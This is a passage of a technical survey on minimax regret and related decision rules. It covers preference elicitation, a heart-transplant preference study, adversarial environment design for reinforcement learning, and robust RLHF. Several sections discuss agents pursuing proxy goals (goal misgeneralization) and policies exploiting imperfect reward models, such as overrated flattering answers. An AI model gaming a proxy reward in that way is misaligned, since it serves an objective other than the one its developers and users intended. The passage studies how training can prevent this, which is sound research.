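A designer could instead keep asking until max regret is zero, which proves that the policy is optimal, or stop when the time another question takes is worth more than the improvement it could bring. Boutilier and colleagues mention both rules. The second requires the designer to judge how much a person's time is worth in the same units as the rewards. Max regret limits how much any information could improve the policy, so a question isn't worth asking if the time it takes is worth more than the max regret. Even if the time is worth less, the question may still be a waste, as the one about polishing was.

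### What the certificate does not cover

When questioning stops, the designer knows that the policy falls at most *τ* short of the best one if the true reward function is among the remaining candidates.

A wrong answer can rule out the true objective. Suppose cleaning the kitchen is worth 2, but the owner misunderstands the first question and says it is worth less than 0.5. The robot stays in the hall with a calculated max regret of 0, while its actual regret is 7. More questions would not expose the mistake. Boutilier and colleagues point out that their methods never ask a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. This saves questions, but it also means the methods can't detect inconsistent answers. They assume that people can answer comfortably and consistently, and Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

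One remedy is to allow a margin of error in the owner's answers. If an answer could be off by up to 1, a "no" to 0.5 leaves kitchen rewards of up to 1.5 possible, and the minimax regret rises from 0 to 2.2. The certificate then allows for some error but guarantees less, and the margin here is still too small to include the true reward of 2.

The true reward function may also have been missing from the candidates from the start. Suppose the owner loves a shiny floor, so polishing is worth 4, although it is worth at most 0 under every candidate. If the robot ends up in the kitchen, where it earns 17, it falls 23 short of the 40 it could earn by polishing. The current-solution rule will not reveal this, because neither the policy nor its rival ever polishes. The rule has the same weakness when the true reward function depends on something the designer left out of the model. The designer can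 look for such problems by asking a few extra questions at random and checking whether the remaining candidates predict the answers.

The certificate covers only the policies that were available when the designer calculated it. Suppose the owner correctly says that the kitchen is worth less than 0.5, and the robot stays in the hall with no regret. The next month, the hall is closed and the robot starts in the kitchen, where it can clean, which is worth between −10 and 5, or stand still, which is worth 0. The minimax regret is now 3.3. The owner's answer is still valid, so the designer can keep the reduced candidate set, but has to recalculate the regret and perhaps ask more questions.

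### Learning the preferences themselves

If the available policies keep changing, it may be better to learn a person's preferences accurately once and reuse them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to deciding who should receive donor hearts. Donor supply, the patients on the waiting list and medical practice all change, so a guarantee for today's policies would soon be out of date.

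Participants compare two sets of results for the whole heart transplant system, rather than choosing which of two patients should get a heart. Six measures describe each set, including the years of life gained per donor, the share of waiting patients who survive a year, and how far the hearts travel. In one question, the second option gains 0.7 more years per donor and has fewer deaths on the waiting list, but gives fewer transplants to patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants can also answer that the options are too close to call. The method assumes that an option's value is a weighted average of the six measures, and the goal is to find each person's weights.

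The questions come in two stages. In the first, the algorithm keeps the set of weights that fit the answers so far and finds a point near its center. It then constructs two options that are equally good under those central weights, so that either answer removes a large part of the set. After up to 30 questions, the second stage sorts samples of the remaining possibilities and discards those that can't be best given the answers. Neither stage takes into account which transplant policies are available.

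The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, needed about 40 questions on average (range 17 to 74). The study excluded people who gave up, typically after about eight questions. Zilberstein and colleagues then asked each remaining participant 10 random questions to check the learned weights. The weights predicted 75.8 percent of the answers, or 80.0 percent excluding those that were too close to call. Many of the misses were near-ties, and accuracy rises to 91.2 percent if predictions that favored the rejected option by no more than 0.1 also count as correct.

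The certificate for minimax regret lacks this kind of check, and the results here show why one is useful. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the weights to within 0.05 only if the answers contain no errors and the person's preferences are a weighted average. In simulations with the largest errors, the distance from the true weights stayed below 0.35, which is seven times the target.

The simulations also included a minimax-regret method, which needed more questions than the new algorithm. This comparison doesn't show that minimax regret chooses poor questions for a single decision. To make the methods comparable, Zilberstein and colleagues had it recover the weights too, by treating every possible combination of results as an available option. If *û* is the estimate and *u* the true list of weights, both scaled to length 1, then

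> regret of *û* under *u* = ½ × (distance between *û* and *u*)<sup>2</sup>

The best achievable value is 1, so finding the weights to within 0.05 means reducing max regret to 0.00125, or about an eighth of one percent of the optimum. A designer who could accept a regret of 5 percent would need to know the weights only to within about 0.32. With a short list of real policies, even less precision might be enough.

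The study's policy results suggest that precise weights are not always necessary. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights, trained a policy to maximize the resulting value, and tested it in a simulation based on transplant data from 2019.

| Policy | Value under the average weights | Share of the best value with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 0.308 | 66% |
| Give each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years | 0.430 | 92% |
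| Policy trained on the average weights | 0.441 | 95% |

The second policy doesn't use the weights, yet it achieves about nine tenths of the improvement over the current policy. Learning this required asking participants, because it depends on how much they care about years of life gained, which had the highest average weight at 0.37. But fewer than 40 questions per person would probably have been enough. The extra precision is valuable if the weights are reused for policies that differ in other ways, or if many people's preferences have to be combined. Weights from different people have no common scale, so the study sets one by scaling each person's list of weights to the same length.

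### Choosing questions with a prior

A designer with a prior can instead use Bayesian elicitation. Each answer updates the probabilities of the candidates, and the designer then asks a question that they expect to be informative or to improve the decision. This handles mistakes more naturally, because a surprising answer makes a candidate less likely without removing it, but it requires a model of how often people make mistakes.

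The two approaches can also disagree about when to stop. Suppose the designer thinks that every kitchen reward between −1 and 2 is equally likely. Going to the kitchen then has an expected value of 3.5, so the robot should stay in the hall. The kitchen would be better with a probability of about 26 percent, and the expected loss from staying is about 0.9, so the designer shouldn't ask a question that costs 1. Under minimax regret, the designer should ask whether the kitchen reward is at least 11/9, because the answer would remove a possible shortfall of 5.2.

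The Bayesian designer is right not to ask if the prior is reliable. Otherwise, the robot may fall 7 short, a risk that can't be seen from the expected loss of 0.9. Boutilier and colleagues argue that reliable priors over the preferences of many different people are hard to obtain, and that bounds are easier to get. They also report that companies using such systems for procurement want a limit on how much money they might forgo, even if the odds of forgoing it are low.

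Boutilier and colleagues note that probabilities, where available, work well alongside minimax regret. A designer could use a rough prior to pick the questions and still wait for max regret to fall below *τ* before stopping. If the prior is poor, the designer may ask more questions than necessary, but the certificate doesn't depend on the prior.

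## What happens when learning agents are trained on each rule?

The planning methods described so far calculate a policy from a model of the world. A reinforcement-learning agent starts with a more or less random policy and improves it by trial and error, usually in simulation. Researchers can apply maximin or minimax regret to such an agent by having an adversary, often another learning program, pick its training environments.

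Dennis and colleagues call this approach unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and the adversary sets them. The agent learns a maximin policy if the adversary picks the mazes where it earns least, and a minimax-regret policy if the adversary picks the mazes where its regret is highest. The usual alternative, domain randomization, sets the parameters at random instead of using an adversary, so the agent maximizes its average value.

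### Estimating regret with a rival agent

Calculating regret requires the best achievable value in a maze the adversary has just built. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates this value with a rival agent that learns alongside the main one.

1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. Both agents try it several times. The estimated regret is the rival's best result minus the main agent's average result.
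3. The main agent learns to lower this number, while the rival and the adversary learn to raise it.

A maximin adversary does best by building a maze whose goal can't be reached. In PAIRED, that maze gives the adversary no reward, because both agents score 0. If the agents score higher for finishing sooner, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the rival agent can solve and the main agent can't, so the mazes get harder as the main agent improves.

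Dennis and colleagues prove that the main agent has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the rival and the adversary could not jointly do more damage. Training may never reach one. In their 2020 experiments, they put trained agents into mazes that the agents had never seen. The two hardest gave these success rates:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
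| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Maximin adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In easier mazes the gaps were smaller.

In another test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Over 300 rounds of training, the researchers raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's to equal to it. At full strength, the maximin adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task possible even without a limit on its strength. Designers can therefore use maximin training if they know how strong an adversary the agent can handle, but they mostly don't need to know this to use PAIRED.

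### Learning the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ask whether the training rule also affects which goal an agent learns. In their main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of most training mazes. A mouse that always heads for that corner earns almost as much reward as one that looks for the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere when people use the system, this mouse will still navigate skillfully to the empty corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent remains capable but pursues a proxy goal that matched the true goal in training.

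Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each maze a level. A level separates the two goals if some policy optimal for the proxy has a value under the true goal more than *C* below the best possible. Let *α* be the share of such levels in training and *β* their share after deployment, and suppose values lie between 0 and 1.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average value. Suppose training stops at a policy within *ε* of the best average. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, that policy may pursue the proxy perfectly and fall more than *βC* short after deployment. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training levels, always going to the corner lowers average value by at most 0.01, so training that gets only within 0.01 of the best average doesn't rule this policy out. The theorem shows only that this mistake is possible.

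By the second theorem, a policy whose maximum regret over all levels is within *ε* of the lowest any policy can achieve falls at most *ε* short of the best value under the true goal, whatever mix of levels it meets after deployment. The proof depends on the agent seeing which level it is in. One policy can then be optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within *ε* of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most *ε* in each level, and so in any mix of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only these policies meet this bound for every possible mix.

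The two theorems use the same *ε*, but it is a much stricter requirement in the second. A policy within *ε* of the best average can fall *ε*/*α* short in the levels that separate the goals, because those levels are rare, while a policy within *ε* of the smallest max regret can't fall more than *ε* short in any level. If training were perfect, maximizing the average would also produce the right behavior in every level that training included. So the advantage of minimax regret depends on how close real training methods can get to the smallest max regret.

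### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Levels that separate the goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
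| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the last task, an agent needs keys to open chests, so collecting them is useful in both kinds of level. But with ten keys and three chests, an agent that collects every key wastes time. The classification is approximate in all three tasks. For example, walls may make the cheese unreachable.

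The experiments varied the share of separating levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They compared three training methods:

- **Domain randomization** trains on randomly drawn levels.
- **Prioritized level replay** draws random levels, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains only on those.
- **ACCEL** also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the results if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could multiply separating levels but could not create one from an ordinary level.

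One version of each of the two regret methods uses a graph algorithm to calculate the exact best value for every level. The other version estimates the best value as the highest result the agent has ever achieved in that level. Neither regret method uses a rival agent.

Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal until the share of training levels that separated it from the true goal reached about 10 percent in the corner and keys tasks and about 1 percent in the dish task. They still did well in ordinary levels, so they had learned the skills but not the true goal. In the corner task, every regret method produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1 percent of the levels separated the goals. ACCEL with exact best values was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of such levels tested. Replay with estimated best values was generally the least robust of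 the regret methods.

The adversary's choices explain most of this. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels fill the store and the mouse practices on them far more often than it would by chance. If training contains no such levels, an adversary that only picks from existing levels has none to repeat. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese prevented the problem even then, because it created the missing levels itself.

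Regret training takes about 80 minutes per run in the two cheese tasks, compared with 40 for domain randomization. But domain randomization did not always catch up when it was trained for longer. In the dish task, training past the usual 200 million steps gradually stopped it from making the mistake at a share of 0.1 percent. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret methods did after 200 million.

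The thresholds of 1 and 10 percent apply only to these tasks. In the dish task, for instance, the agent's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's position only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When each appeared once, all the methods, including domain randomization, were somewhat robust even at small shares.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

ACCEL with estimated best values did worse than domain randomization in the keys task. An agent that has learned to hoard keys rarely opens three scarce chests quickly by chance, so its highest result so far can be well below the best achievable value. Suppose it averages 1 where 2.5 is possible, and its highest result is 1.1. Its true regret is 1.5, but the estimate based on its highest result is 0.1. The adversary will choose a level with a true regret of only 0.5 over this one if the estimate there is accurate.

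Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that ACCEL's flexibility made this worse, since it can make many copies of a level it has overrated. ACCEL did well when it used the exact best achievable values, which is good evidence that the estimate caused the problem. But exact values were available only because the tasks were small enough for a graph algorithm to solve. The best achievable value is usually unknown in tasks that require a learning agent.

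One way to estimate regret is to train a rival agent, as PAIRED does, but the estimate is again too low if the rival fails in the same levels as the main agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest using the predictions of a value network, a neural network that learns how much reward to expect. Alexander Rutherford and others proposed in 2024 that the adversary should instead choose levels by how much the agent could learn from them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that researchers had not yet studied whether this prevents goal misgeneralization.

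### Why maximin training failed

In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents using replay and two versions of ACCEL, with an adversary that looks for levels with the lowest value instead of the highest regret. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels. In the corner task, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80 percent of the stored levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18 percent of randomly generated ordinary levels. The mouse earns nothing in these levels whatever it does, so it can't learn from them.

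The problem is partly in the maximin rule itself. If a level is worth 0 under every policy, maximin ranks all policies equally, as it did with the objective that made every option worth −5. Under this rule, a mouse that ignores the cheese is therefore as good a choice as any other.

Removing the unsolvable levels would change this. Reaching the cheese is worth 1, each step of delay multiplies that by 0.999, and a run lasts at most 128 steps. The best achievable value in a solvable level is therefore at least 0.88, so a maximin policy would have to reach the cheese at least 88 percent of the time in every level. Since the best values would differ by at most 0.12, its max regret would be at most 0.12 above the lowest possible. For this task, the theoretical case against maximin therefore depends on the unsolvable levels. Training could still fail without them, because the adversary could keep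 picking levels that the mouse had not yet learned to solve, and the mouse would again get no reward.

### When regret training stalls

The second theorem's guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see which level it is in. Suppose two mazes look identical, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and a wrong turn ends the run. If reaching the goal is worth 1, every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two mazes. In a third maze, the agent's regret is 0.3 and could fall to zero. A regret-maximizing adversary keeps choosing the first two mazes, where the agent can't improve, so the agent never practices in the third.

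*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* reports that this happens in experiments and proposes a refinement called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. In outline, the agent first minimizes its largest regret. It then keeps the behavior that achieved this minimum, reduces the largest regret among the remaining levels, and repeats. The resulting policy is still a minimax-regret policy, so it keeps the original guarantee. The paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, continued to learn after ordinary regret training had stalled.

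### Uncertain levels and uncertain objectives

In all these experiments, the adversary changes the level but never the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct even in the rare levels that separate the goals, where designers are likely to overlook mistakes. Suppose the reward function also counts a picture of cheese as cheese. An adversary that maximizes regret under this function may pick mazes with pictures in them, and the mouse will become very good at finding pictures. Regret training can therefore teach a mistaken objective more thoroughly than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods should treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels.

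Uncertain objectives are also harder to handle than uncertain levels. The mouse can see where the cheese is, so a single policy can have no regret in any maze, but an agent usually can't observe which candidate objective is true. In the three-option table, even the best mixture of plans has a maximum regret of 4.42, which better training cannot reduce. The maze experiments therefore support minimax regret as a way to find and correct an agent's mistakes about a known goal, but they are only indirect evidence about choosing among several possible goals.

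### Language models with an uncertain reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes closer to the problem of uncertain objectives because its reward function is an estimate, a reward model that developers fit to people's comparisons of answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and others in which the estimated reward kept rising during training, while the score from a better reward model rose at first and then fell.

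In the paper's algorithm, the adversary can change the estimated rewards of the answers to a prompt by a total of *δ*. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of giving answer *i* and *r<sub>i</sub>* is its estimated reward, then

> worst-case value = average estimated reward − *δ* × (largest *p<sub>i</sub>*)
>
> max regret = *δ* + max over *i* of ( *r<sub>i</sub>* − *δp<sub>i</sub>* ) − average estimated reward

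Suppose there are three possible answers with estimated rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and *δ* is 2.

| Rule | Probability of each answer | Average estimated reward | Worst-case value | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate | 100%, 0%, 0% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimax regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Maximin | 50%, 50%, 0% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under maximin, the penalty depends only on the largest probability, not on which answer has it. Under minimax regret, the policy gives the most probability to the answer with the highest estimate and some to its closest competitor. The paper proves that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, even if its estimates are off, the minimax-regret policy's true value is at least as high as the maximin policy's. If the ranking is wrong, the maximin policy can do better. For example, if the first two answers are really worth 2 and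 3, the maximin policy's true value is 2.5 and the minimax-regret policy's is 2.25.

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the training algorithm works with a sample. It adds a bonus to each sampled answer's estimated reward, based on a comparison that favors answers with high estimates and low probabilities. It also increases *δ* as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is less reliable for unfamiliar answers.

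The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. A separate reward model scored the results. It and the reward model used in training agreed on 85.7 percent of comparisons. The table gives each method's largest improvement over the starting model, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Highest improvement |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, bonus shared among answers, *δ* adjusted during training | 1.43 |
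| Estimated reward only (GRPO, a standard algorithm) | 1.27 |
| Estimated reward only (PPO, another standard algorithm) | 1.20 |
| Minimax regret, whole bonus to one answer | 1.17 |
| Several reward models, average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Several reward models, plain average | 0.94 |
| Maximin | 0.79 |

Both versions of minimax regret did much better than maximin, but the simpler one did slightly worse than both standard algorithms. Minimax regret's advantage over ordinary training therefore depended on how the algorithm approximated regret, as it did in the keys task.

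The experiment measures average quality according to one judge, which maximin is not designed to maximize. It can show that maximin was too cautious for this reward model, but not how well each method would protect users if the reward model were badly wrong. The judge was another reward model rather than a group of people, and the researchers used a stronger reward model to tune the settings. The language model was very small by current standards.

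Two of the methods in the table use several reward models, but neither applies maximin or minimax regret to them. One averages the models, which treats them like equally likely candidates. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement, which is a compromise between the average and a worst case.

### The starting model as a benchmark

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a policy and a reward model against each other, using a fixed reference model as the benchmark. The policy maximizes and the reward model minimizes

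> (policy's value − reference model's value) + *β* × (reward model's error on the comparison data)

Here *β* is a positive number that determines how much the error counts. The first part is the apprenticeship game with the reference model as the expert. The second part limits the adversary, because choosing a reward model that contradicts people's comparisons raises the total that the adversary is minimizing. Junca and Leiva's penalty for objectives far from the designer's guess works similarly.

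Suppose a reward model overrates long, flattering answers that rarely appear in the data. The adversary can lower their score with almost no increase in error, so the policy gains little by producing them. If the comparisons clearly show that people prefer a kind of answer, lowering its score would increase the error substantially, so the policy can safely produce more of it. As in the apprenticeship game, the policy can always fall back on copying its benchmark.

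Developers often add a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model. The paper argues that the game is already pessimistic enough without it. According to its analysis, the penalty makes the policy too cautious and learning less efficient. This argument depends on the data containing enough comparisons to expose a bad answer. If people never compared a certain kind of answer with anything else, the reward model can rate it very low, and the policy will avoid it even if it is excellent.

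The reward models in this game are different explanations of the same comparisons, not the preferences of different groups. The regret method for language models allows users to have different reward functions, but it averages them, so a policy can do well on average while serving some users badly. Protecting the group that does worst would require a separate candidate objective for each group, and the designer would again need a common scale to compare these objectives.
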